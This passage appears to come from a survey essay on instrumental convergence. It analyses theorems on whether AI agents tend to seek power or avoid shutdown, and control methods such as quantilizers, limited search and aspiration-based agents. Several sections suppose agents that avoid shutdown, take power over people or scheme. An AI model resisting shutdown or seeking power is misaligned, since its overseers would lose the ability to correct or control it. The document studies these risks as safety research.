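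He also lets Sia care about which act she performs, so no two acts can lead to exactly the same world. If she loves calculating the digits of π, for example, she might not want to stop in order to disempower humanity, even if doing so would give her more computers.

On these assumptions, either of any two acts is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, however, some are more likely than others to be the best. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many independent numbers, so it will usually be middling. An act with a certain result depends on one number, which can be very high or very low. Gallow makes this exact by assuming that the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ for every world. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then

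σ · √(Σ P(W)²), summing over all worlds W

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. The square root is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

This bias is small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities that Sia chooses them are 38, 33 and 29 percent. If one act is a fair coin toss and the other two have certain results, the formula gives about 30 percent for the coin toss and 35 percent for each of the others. Gallow also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being the best, which is a quarter when n is 3. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own intelligence, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

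Gallow finds a second bias when Sia makes several choices in a row. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the values she places on them all have the same distribution, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits on the first day nine times in ten. She has to take the last prize if she reaches it. "Take the first prize" and "take the seventh" are still equally likely to be better, as with any two acts, but nine of the ten plans start with waiting.

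Gallow and Turner largely agree about the mathematics here, but they disagree about whether a bias towards having more choices amounts to a bias towards power or survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

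He also finds that Sia tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to the first prize. She compares one world in which her desires change with the better of two in which they don't. If the values of all three worlds have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

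Gallow's independence assumption is questionable, since agents that care about anything recognisable will usually value similar worlds similarly. In an exchange about a draft, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of and said he was trying to be charitable to the thesis. He asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. The theorems don't supply one, because they don't specify how likely each orbit is.

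The bias against chance depends on how many acts the agent compares. If a planner draws two acts uniformly, each is equally likely to be the better one when averaged over Sia's possible desires, so the planner chooses every act equally often and has no bias against chance. The bias appears only with three or more draws. The bias towards waiting does not depend on the number of draws. A planner that draws whole plans uniformly waits on the first day nine times in ten, on average.

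### Situations that no notion of power can rank

Tarsney thinks that Gallow and Thorstad have found a lack of good arguments for convergence rather than good arguments against it, and he tries to supply an argument for it. His "random agent" is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution in which all permutations of a utility function are equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

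He then defines three grades of convergence for a ranking of situations. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two situations, one ranked above the other.

- The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

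These conditions must hold for every distribution that Tarsney allows. How well power meets them depends on what it means for one situation to give more power than another.

| X gives more power than Y if | Grade |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | Weak |
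| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | Strict |

The third row is the closest to Turner and colleagues' idea of a copy. Tarsney shows why it gets only the weak grade with an example in which one path leads to a single lottery, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. The other path offers two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path has more options, but the agent should take it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, which is true half the time. But a planner that draws two of the three lotteries uniformly takes the second path two times in three, averaged over the two preferences, because two of the three lotteries are there.

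Gallow considers results of this kind too easy. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful too. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that an agent may sacrifice something to get power. Suppose it can either take a situation worth 0.5 or gamble on a more powerful one worth 0.75, at the risk of an outcome worth 0. It should gamble if the risk is below one-third. His results also cover survival, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it were dead. He admits that real choices seldom fit the first two rows of the table, because almost every choice rules out something that another would allow.

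Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations if the ranking must be at least weakly convergent, and strictly convergent wherever it puts one situation above another. For ten outcomes, his proof compares two situations. In situation X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In situation Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/12 each.

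An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. In X it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, while in Y it can get only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and it gets 1/9 in X but 3/12 in Y. Permuting either agent's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change which situation it prefers. Distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions can give either kind of agent a probability as close to 1 as we like, so we can't say which situation a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals.

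Sampling makes the prediction harder still. X and Y each offer ten options. Suppose the easy-to-please agent draws twice uniformly from the 20. Only one option in X is better than the typical option in Y, and the agent will probably miss it. The other nine in X each have an expected utility of 8/9, compared with 11/12 for nine of the ten in Y. The agent therefore chooses Y about 65 percent of the time, although a perfect planner with the same goal would always choose X. It is more likely to choose Y with two to 13 draws, and X with 14 or more. The hard-to-please agent shows exactly the reverse pattern. To predict what such agents will choose, we need to know both what kind of goal they have and how many plans they examine.

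Tarsney expects better predictions where an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser could not be in a better situation, because it could have its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, he thinks convergence may predict little. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he assumes that the agent will find its best option, but a planner that samples may miss it.

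### Goals over whole histories

The results so far come from counting goals by how they rank outcomes, but an agent might also care about everything that happens along the way. Suppose Pac-Man has ten moves, each left or right, and moving left first kills him. If death ends the game, one possible history starts with left and 512 start with right. If each history has a different utility, right is the best first move under 512 of every 513 permutations of those utilities.

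If the world also contains a log that records his ten button presses even if he is dead, each first move leads to 512 different histories. Each first move is then best under exactly half the permutations, so the tendency to survive disappears. Critics find this suspicious because the log is a tiny addition to the world. They add that any environment whose present state reveals the agent's whole past already contains such a log. With utilities over histories, almost any behaviour can also be optimal for some goal. A robot that only twitches is optimal if its utility function gives 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else.

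Turner accepts that utilities spread uniformly over histories produce no convergence, but answers that the goals people give to machines have much more structure. A typical reward function scores states and sums the scores over time, so an agent that stays in the game can collect more. It is easy to reward an exact sequence of button presses if the state includes a log of them, but much harder to find a natural reward for the states of the game that makes Pac-Man begin by circling the maze counterclockwise. Turner adds that an ordinary security camera would not work like the log, because a destroyed robot can no longer influence what the camera records. He suspects that convergence would return if simpler goals were more probable, but he has not proved it.

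This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that real goals are far from uniformly distributed. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations starts from the same premise. If we need to know which goals are likely, we can't tell from the count alone whether those goals favour power.

A best-of-k planner has the same problem. Half of the 1,024 sequences of button presses start with each move. If the planner draws uniformly from these sequences and values each recorded history separately, it dies half the time for any k, averaged over the permutations.

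### Rewards and the goals that agents learn

Turner now thinks that the original theorem put too much weight on optimal policies, and that the paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get. Rewards determine how the system changes during training, but they don't have to become its goal. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever functions a system learns to optimise internally. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

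Turner thinks the later result about retargetable agents suffers less from this problem, because it also covers the policies that agents learn in training. He still considers it informative about decision-makers that care about things in the world, such as how many diamonds or paperclips a choice will produce. But if training can produce goals that nobody rewarded, changing the reward function may not redirect the agent in the way retargetability requires. This second problem arises however many plans the agent examines, because it concerns where the agent's goal comes from.

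Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to restate the result in terms of what an agent learns. They assume that the agent ends up with one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. These goals could include both "open chests" and "collect keys" if the two earned the same rewards. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

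The swapping argument can work within the set of goals that fit the training because training does not constrain the values of outcomes that never came up. Swapping the values of two such outcomes therefore produces another goal that fits. The same argument can apply to best-of-k planners, provided they draw their options uniformly and the options have the required symmetry.

This partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore training. But it doesn't show how likely training is to produce each goal that fits, and Thorstad classes it as a result about shutdown rather than the pursuit of power. Swaps also can't change what training has settled. If the agent has learned exactly how much to value being shut down, every goal left in the set gives shutdown that same value.

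## The case that limiting the search protects against power-seeking

Thorstad and Gallow ask which goals an agent is likely to have. Other researchers take the goal as given and try to limit how hard the agent searches for ways to achieve it. This could help because plans for gaining great power over people are unusual. Someone listing ways to raise a company's profits would write down many ordinary ideas before reaching "take control of the central bank". An agent that examines only a hundred plans will probably never consider that one, and so won't carry it out, however well it would serve the agent's goal.

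This argument needs a proposal distribution that rarely draws plans for gaining power. It can't work if every plan is equally likely to be drawn. When draws are uniform and outcomes are certain, a planner that examines two plans is as likely to end up with power, averaged over an orbit, as one that examines them all.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea into a precise design in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The paper's abstract describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A maximiser would cause a crash if that were the most profitable plan.

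A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability before anyone considers its utility. This could be the probability that a human would choose the plan. The designers also pick a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the plans by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until they reach q.
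3. It draws one of the plans it has passed, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If a plan straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. The agent imitates the base distribution when q = 1, and as q approaches 0, it takes the best plan with any base probability.

Suppose human traders choose among four plans, and the agent cares only about profit.

| Plan | Profit | Base probability |
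|---|---|---|
| Crash the market | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Shrewd trade | 50 | 0.199 |
| Routine trade | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bad trade | −20 | 0.3 |

With q = 0.1, the top tenth contains all of the crash's probability, 0.001, and 0.099 of the shrewd trade's. Dividing both by 0.1 gives the quantilizer a 0.01 probability of choosing the crash and a 0.99 probability of choosing the shrewd trade. The following comparison of four ways of choosing assumes that a crash does 10,000 of damage to other people and that the agent's utility function ignores this damage.

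| Decision rule | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 0.001 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.010 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Best of 10 draws | 0.010 | 55.2 | 99.6 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The quantilizer makes about six times the traders' profit and does ten times the damage, while the maximiser does a thousand times the damage.

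### The bound on expected cost

Write D(x) for the base probability of plan x and Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Plans above the cut-off have Q(x) = D(x)/q, plans below it have Q(x) = 0, and a plan that straddles it falls in between. So for every plan,

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

Now let c(x) be a cost that the agent's utility function leaves out. If no cost is negative, we can multiply both sides by c(x) and add up over all plans:

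Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(x) · c(x)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. If the cost c(x) is 1 for plans that seek power and 0 for all others, the quantilizer's chance of choosing a power-seeking plan is at most 1/q times the chance under the base distribution.

The designers only need to be confident that plans drawn from the base distribution cause little harm in expectation. They don't have to know what the harm is or which plans cause it. This is an advantage because the danger comes from things nobody thought to put in the utility function.

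Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof. Suppose a rule makes some plan t times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the whole cost falls on that plan, the rule's expected cost is t times the base distribution's. A rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost therefore can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, a quantilizer gets the most expected utility by making the best plans as likely as possible. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply* calls this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since developers of language models already penalise departures from a base model.

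Carey shows that the bound depends heavily on the assumption that costs are never negative. For example, suppose one trader in a hundred reports a fault in the exchange's software, which prevents enormous losses but earns nothing. An agent that ranks plans by profit stops making these reports, and the bound doesn't include the resulting loss. If a plan's hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but their harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer in between.

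### The matching bound for a best-of-k planner

A best-of-k planner can carry out only a plan that it has drawn. If plans that seek power have a total probability p in each draw, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is never more than k × p. So

P(the planner seeks power) ≤ k · p

This holds for every utility function and every proposal distribution. The same reasoning applies to a single plan, so a best-of-k planner chooses any given plan with at most k times its proposal probability, and its expected cost is at most k times the expected cost under the proposal distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/k has the same bounds but usually gets a little more expected utility, as the trading example shows.

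If the chance p that a sampled plan is power-seeking is one in a million, and the planner samples k = 100 plans per decision, it carries out a power-seeking plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, even if its utility function ranks power above everything else. At a million samples the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. A planner that ranks power above everything else then carries out a power-seeking plan with probability 0.63.

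An agent can draw more plans without weakening the guarantee. The comment on *Explained Simply* mentions an agent that draws N actions and picks at random from the top few percent. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 plans and picks one of the best ten at random. On average, 1,000 × p of the draws are power-seeking, and the agent picks each draw with probability at most 1/10, so its chance of seeking power is at most 100 × p. That is the same bound as for an agent that picks the best of 100 draws. The protection depends on how strongly the agent selects among the plans, and examining few plans is one way to keep the selection weak.

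The bound applies to a single decision, so it gives less protection as a system makes more decisions. An agent that draws 100 plans per decision, and always chooses a plan that takes power if it draws one, has a 63 percent chance of taking power at least once over 10,000 decisions.

The protection is weaker if the agent chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose a power grab has three steps, each with a proposal probability of 1/100, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. An agent that draws 100 complete plans will choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions. But if the agent draws 100 options at every step and always ranks the next step of the power grab first, it takes each step with probability 0.63 and completes all three about one time in four. In general, drawing k complete plans multiplies the probability of a given plan by at most k, while drawing k options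 at each of n steps can multiply it by up to kⁿ. MIRI likewise reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

Limiting the search also makes an agent less likely to find good plans. If a human would propose a working cure for some disease one time in a billion, an agent that draws 100 such proposals will find it at most once in ten million attempts. The limit makes rare cures and rare catastrophes alike unlikely, so it suits tasks where doing somewhat better than the base distribution is enough.

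### What happened when people built quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent saw only a flawed measure of success. In Mountain Car, a car started between two hills and had to reach a finishing line as quickly as possible, but the reward measured how far to the right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the agent received the game's score, although the designer didn't want it to earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

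Carey built a quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate recordings of people playing, using only the fraction with the highest flawed scores. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed score.

The maximising agents exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the designer's real measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of the base distribution and only approximates the ideal rule, so it can fall short of the guarantee.

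These tests support the view that weak selection makes an agent less likely to exploit a flawed goal. None of the tasks gave the agent a chance to resist shutdown or gain power over anyone, so the tests are only indirect evidence about power-seeking. It is also unclear how to apply the method to much more capable systems. A proponent of risk-averse AI, a related idea, calls training a quantilizer an open problem in a comment thread at Forethought.

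### Why a uniform base distribution removes the protection

Item 7 of Turner and Tadepalli's Proposition A.11 seems to contradict all this. It extends the result for best-of-k planners to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which therefore tend to seek power just as maximisers do.

Both results are correct, and an example with 1,000 outcomes shows why they are compatible. Death is one outcome, and Pac-Man must survive to reach the other 999. With a uniform base distribution and q = 0.01, he picks at random from his ten best outcomes. He favours survival under every permutation, because he survives nine times in ten if death is among those ten and always survives if it isn't.

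Taylor's bound also holds here, but it places no useful limit on the probability of survival. Survival has a base probability of 0.999, and dividing this by 0.01 gives an upper bound of 99.9, far above the maximum possible probability of 1. The bound does limit Pac-Man's probability of dying to at most 0.001/0.01, or one in ten, because it constrains outcomes that are rare under the base distribution, as death is here.

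If the base distribution instead gives plans requiring power a total probability of one in a million, an agent with the same q seeks power with probability at most 1/10,000 under every utility function. No permutation of the utilities can make the agent favour those plans. The theorem doesn't apply, because the agent's choice now depends on the base probabilities of plans as well as their expected utilities.

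*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a uniform choice can be safe in a different setting, where the agent sometimes sees a false reward, for example because of a broken sensor. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states are truly good and five bad ones falsely appear good, it settles in a bad one less than 5 percent of the time. An agent that looks for the highest observed reward could end up in a bad one every time. But the agent must be able to visit every state and then go to the one it picks, so the environment can't contain a state it can never leave, such as death. The result also requires that there be few bad states, whereas Turner and Tadepalli worry that most outcomes require power.

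Turner sees a further problem even when the base distribution is mostly safe. A typical plan may be safe because it does nothing interesting, and people would then rerun the agent until it did. Suppose at most 1 run in 10,000 leads to power, and 1 in 50 produces an interesting result of any kind. If power-seeking plans count as interesting and the operators accept only interesting results, up to 1 in 200 of the plans they accept could be power-seeking. They therefore need a base distribution that is safe among the plans they would accept.

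So the case for limited search depends on where the base distribution comes from. Turner thinks imitating people is much less likely to lead to catastrophe, because changing a utility function doesn't redirect an imitator and people seldom demonstrate catastrophic plans.

### Which satisficers the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that knows every option that reaches its threshold and picks one of them uniformly at random, and they claim their result about satisficing only for such agents. A person who satisfices is more likely to consider plans one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough.

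Suppose an agent draws plans from a proposal distribution D until one meets its threshold. If a fraction s of draws would pass, the agent needs 1/s draws on average and chooses each passing plan x with probability D(x)/s. If D is uniform, this agent is exactly the satisficer in the theorem. If D isn't uniform, the theorem doesn't apply, but a bound similar to the quantilizer's does, with s in place of q. For example, if one draw in 100 is good enough and one in a million seeks power, the agent chooses a power-seeking plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

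This protection lasts only while the threshold is modest. If the threshold is so high that only one plan in 500,000 passes, and all the power-seeking plans are among those that pass, the agent seeks power half the time. An older objection to satisficers is that building a maximiser can be an excellent way to reach a threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes delegating to a maximiser rare enough.

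### Aiming at a target

In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues argue that safety researchers should put much more effort into agents that do not maximise an objective function. A quantilizer still ranks plans by a utility function, which may be a poor proxy for what people want. The designs Heitzig and colleagues propose use no utility function and instead give the agent a target, called an aspiration. If the target is an expected 100 paperclips, for example, the agent could meet it by tossing a coin between a plan that makes 60 and a plan that makes 140.

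Turner claimed that no scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency to seek power. In a discussion of the aspiration-based designs, a member of the group developing them accepted this for maximisers, quantilizers and satisficers, but saw no formal proof of the general claim and suspected that it relied on the assumption that the agent chooses among plans at random. The group instead wants the agent to use explicit safety criteria to choose among the many plans that can usually meet a target.

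Theorem A.13 in Turner and Tadepalli gives a general proof that doesn't assume a random choice. It covers any rule that distinguishes options only by their expected utility, including one that aims at a target, so giving up maximisation is not enough to avoid the theorem. If Pac-Man's three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and he aims for exactly 5, he dies only when death is worth 5, so he survives under four of the six permutations of those values. The result is the same if we call the numbers paperclips instead of utilities, because we can permute them in the same way.

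The group is right that the theorem doesn't cover its designs with safety criteria, because their rules take account of how much power an outcome gives the agent as well as what it is worth. Suppose Pac-Man accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and, among those, chooses the one that leaves him with the least power. Death is then acceptable under four of the six permutations, and he chooses it in all four. He survives only in the two where death is worth 0, so the tendency has reversed.

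Such an agent has to measure power, which is difficult. The group has considered several existing measures, including how many states the agent can still reach, and has been developing others. Counting reachable states may take far too much computation in a realistic environment, so the group hopes that an approximation the agent can compute step by step will be good enough.

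## Which plans the planner samples

Turner and Tadepalli's best-of-k theorem assumes that the planner is equally likely to sample each outcome lottery, however many plans lead to it. A real planner samples plans, so it considers an outcome more often when many plans lead to it than when only one does.

The difference can be large. Suppose Pac-Man plans ten moves ahead and has five possible moves at each step, one of which is fatal. A random sequence of ten moves keeps him alive with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If he instead picked one of his three outcomes at random and then worked out how to get there, he would survive two times in three. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli compare this distinction to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

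### When most plans are fatal

Suppose Pac-Man has 20 plans. Eighteen lead to death, one to the cherry and one to the apple. He draws k of the 20 at random, with repeats allowed, and carries out the best.

If death is his best outcome, he survives only if none of his draws is fatal, which has probability 0.1ᵏ. If death is his worst outcome, he dies only if every draw is fatal, which has probability 0.9ᵏ. If death is second, he dies only if he draws at least one fatal plan and never draws the one plan that leads to his favourite fruit, which has probability 0.95ᵏ − 0.05ᵏ. The table gives his chance of survival.

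| Plans drawn | Death is best | Death is second | Death is worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.302 | 0.522 | 0.274 |
| 14 | 0.000 | 0.512 | 0.771 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.995 | 0.639 |
| Perfect planner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

With two draws, death is more likely than survival under all six permutations of his utilities, even the two that rank death last. This reverses the tendency the theorem predicts. Survival becomes more likely from seven draws on if death ranks last, and from 14 draws on if death ranks second. With 14 or more draws, survival is therefore more likely under four of the six permutations, which matches the theorem.

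The average column also differs from the uniform case, where it stayed at 0.667 for any number of draws. Here it starts at 0.1 and climbs after the second draw. The average is the same for one draw and two because a planner that compares only two plans is, on average over the permutations, equally likely to pick either. So with this sampler, an agent that examines fewer plans is less likely to end up with power.

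Enough sampling removes a reversal of this kind if every outcome has some chance of being drawn, because the planner's choices approach those of a perfect planner as the number of draws grows. The number of draws needed depends on how rare the important outcomes are. If an outcome has a small probability p in each draw, the planner needs about 0.69/p draws for an even chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 14 draws when p is one in 20, and about 693,000 when p is one in a million.

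A sampler can also be biased towards survival. If two of the 20 plans were fatal and nine led to each fruit, Pac-Man would be more likely to survive than die under all six permutations if the planner drew at most six plans. With two draws, his average chance of survival would be 0.9 instead of 0.667.

All this assumes that Pac-Man doesn't care how he dies. If he gave each of the 18 deaths its own utility, they would count as separate outcomes, and all 20 outcomes would be equally likely in each draw. The theorem would then apply, but with the deaths as the larger set. The 18 deaths contain nine copies of the pair of fruits, so at least nine times as many permutations would favour death as favour survival. Drawing more plans would not change that.

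### Outcomes that need a long exact sequence

Plans for gaining power are often long, and a mistake at any step can ruin them. Suppose an outcome requires ten correct choices in a row, with five actions to choose from each time. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. If only one of them works, a planner that draws whole sequences at random needs about 6.8 million draws for an even chance of finding it. If a thousand of them work, it needs only about 6,800.

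The same difficulty arises in Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player starts in a room with a key and can find swords, torches and amulets elsewhere in the temple. They first consider a perfect planner whose reward depends only on the screen it will see after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, because there are more places to be and more combinations of points and items. If leaving allows at least n times as many screens as staying, for a whole number n, then at least n times as many permutations of the reward function favour leaving as favour staying. A planner that picks a final screen at random and then works out how to reach it is more likely to leave than to stay under every reward function.

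Turner and Tadepalli then replace the perfect planner with learning algorithms, and the reward with a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. They write that DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns Atari games by trial and error, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward function of this form. Raising the reward for swords can't help, because a reward the agent never encounters has no effect on what it learns. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room, and the theorem does not apply to it.

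An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, however, can be retargeted by changing its rewards. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that stores how to return to places it has found, to be even more retargetable.

An agent needs far fewer tries to find an exact sequence if it can tell when it has made a correct move and can return to that point. It then needs an average of five tries per step, or 50 for all ten steps. A skilled proposer also reduces the number of tries. One that suggests the correct action four times in five at each step produces the whole sequence about once in nine attempts.

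This weakens the protection that comes from power-seeking plans being rare. Developers want systems that propose long, workable plans, and the skills that make those plans common could make power-seeking plans common too. Whether they do depends on which long plans the system has learned to propose.

### A conjecture about uneven draws

The tendency to seek power might persist when the planner samples some plans more often than others, as long as the sampling isn't biased against plans that seek power. Turner and Tadepalli state a version of this for quantilizers as Conjecture B.13, without proof. As before, A is the set of options that don't require power and B is a set that contains n copies of A. If the base distribution gives every option in B at least as much probability as any option in A, then under the conjecture at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A.

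The three-outcome Pac-Man case agrees with it. Suppose death has a base probability of 0.2, the cherry 0.3 and the apple 0.5. If the quantilizer's fraction q is below 0.4, it favours death under the two permutations that rank death first, and survival under the other four. If q is above 0.4, it favours survival under all six. A best-of-k planner with the same probabilities favours survival under all six permutations if it takes up to three draws, and under four of them if it takes more.

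The condition on the base distribution matters. If death has a base probability of 0.9 and each fruit 0.05, as in the example with 20 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 favours death under every permutation. It again favours survival under four permutations only when q falls below 0.1.

The conjecture holds whenever A and B don't overlap and together contain every option. To see why, suppose the quantilizer favours A, so A has more than half the total probability. Exchanging the utilities of A with those of one of its copies in B may raise or lower the quantilizer's utility cut-off.

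- If the cut-off falls or stays the same, the copy now has the utilities that A had, and it has at least as much base probability. It therefore gets at least as much as A did, which is more than half.
- If the cut-off rises, A now has the utilities that the copy had, and it has no more base probability. It therefore gets no more than the copy did, which is less than half.

Either way, the exchange makes B the favourite. The same comparison of cut-offs shows that two different exchanges never produce the same utility function, so the counting argument is valid.

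The conjecture is false as stated when there are options outside A and B. Suppose Pac-Man has four plans, with base probabilities of 0.2 for certain death, 0.2 for a certain cherry, 0.1 for a coin toss between death and the apple, and 0.5 for a coin toss between the cherry and the apple. Let A contain only certain death and B only the certain cherry. Exchanging death and the cherry turns each plan into another of the four, so B contains one copy of A, with the same base probability. The conjecture therefore implies that the cherry is favoured under at least as many permutations as death. The table shows the results for utilities of 10, 8 and 0 and q = 0.3.

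| Death | Cherry | Apple | Plans in the top 30 percent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | Death, then part of cherry | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | Death, then death-or-apple toss | Death |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | Death-or-apple toss, then death | Death |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | Cherry, then part of death | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Cherry, then part of cherry-or-apple toss | Cherry |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | Part of cherry-or-apple toss | Neither |

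Death is favoured three times and the cherry twice. In the last row, the toss between the cherry and the apple is so common that it fills the whole top 30 percent and excludes the certain cherry. In the third row, the toss between death and the apple is too rare to exclude certain death. If we put each coin toss in the same set as the certain outcome it includes, A and B cover all four plans and the conjecture holds again.

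So how often the planner draws its other plans can matter even when it draws each plan for gaining power as often as each plan that does without it.

### Random plans that achieve something difficult

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, April 2023) considers a random plan that is known to succeed, unlike the plans sampled so far, which may fail. The plan is drawn from all those that could be written in some formal language, with more weight on shorter ones. All we know about it is that it would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal, such as inventing software that runs a fast emulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

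He gives three reasons. A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. And people are potential threats, while their bodies and the things they need to live are resources. He thinks the danger comes from the task and the work needed to achieve it, so it doesn't depend on the system being an agent with a self or having a hostile attitude. He accepts that some successful plans would be safe, but thinks the vast majority would not.

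Suppose that one sampled plan in a million takes power. For an easy goal, ordinary plans might succeed one time in ten and power-taking plans one time in two. Then only about five in every million successful plans take power. For a very hard goal, ordinary plans might succeed one time in a billion and power-taking plans one time in 100. Then about ten in every 11 successful plans take power, although the sampler hasn't changed.

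These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how much more often the power-taking plans succeed. The weighting by length also works against Bensinger's second reason. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, adding a particular 20-bit instruction to seize resources makes the plan about a million times less likely to be drawn. The longer version is more common among successful plans only if the instruction makes success more than a million times more likely. His first reason, that the task already requires dangerous capabilities, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on adding an instruction.

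A small sample would avoid this danger because it would almost never contain a successful plan. With the numbers above, about one draw in 90 million succeeds. The argument concerns systems good enough to find such plans, so it also needs a premise about how they find them. Bensinger's premise is that, in the ways that matter, current machine learning is on course to produce something more like a randomly sampled plan than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He thinks this applies even to systems trained to imitate people, if such systems can become that capable, because a system can predict people without being like them.

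Critics of counting arguments would reject this premise. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a related argument about goals. According to that argument, training will probably produce schemers (AI systems that pretend to share our aims while planning to gain power) because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion we know to be wrong.

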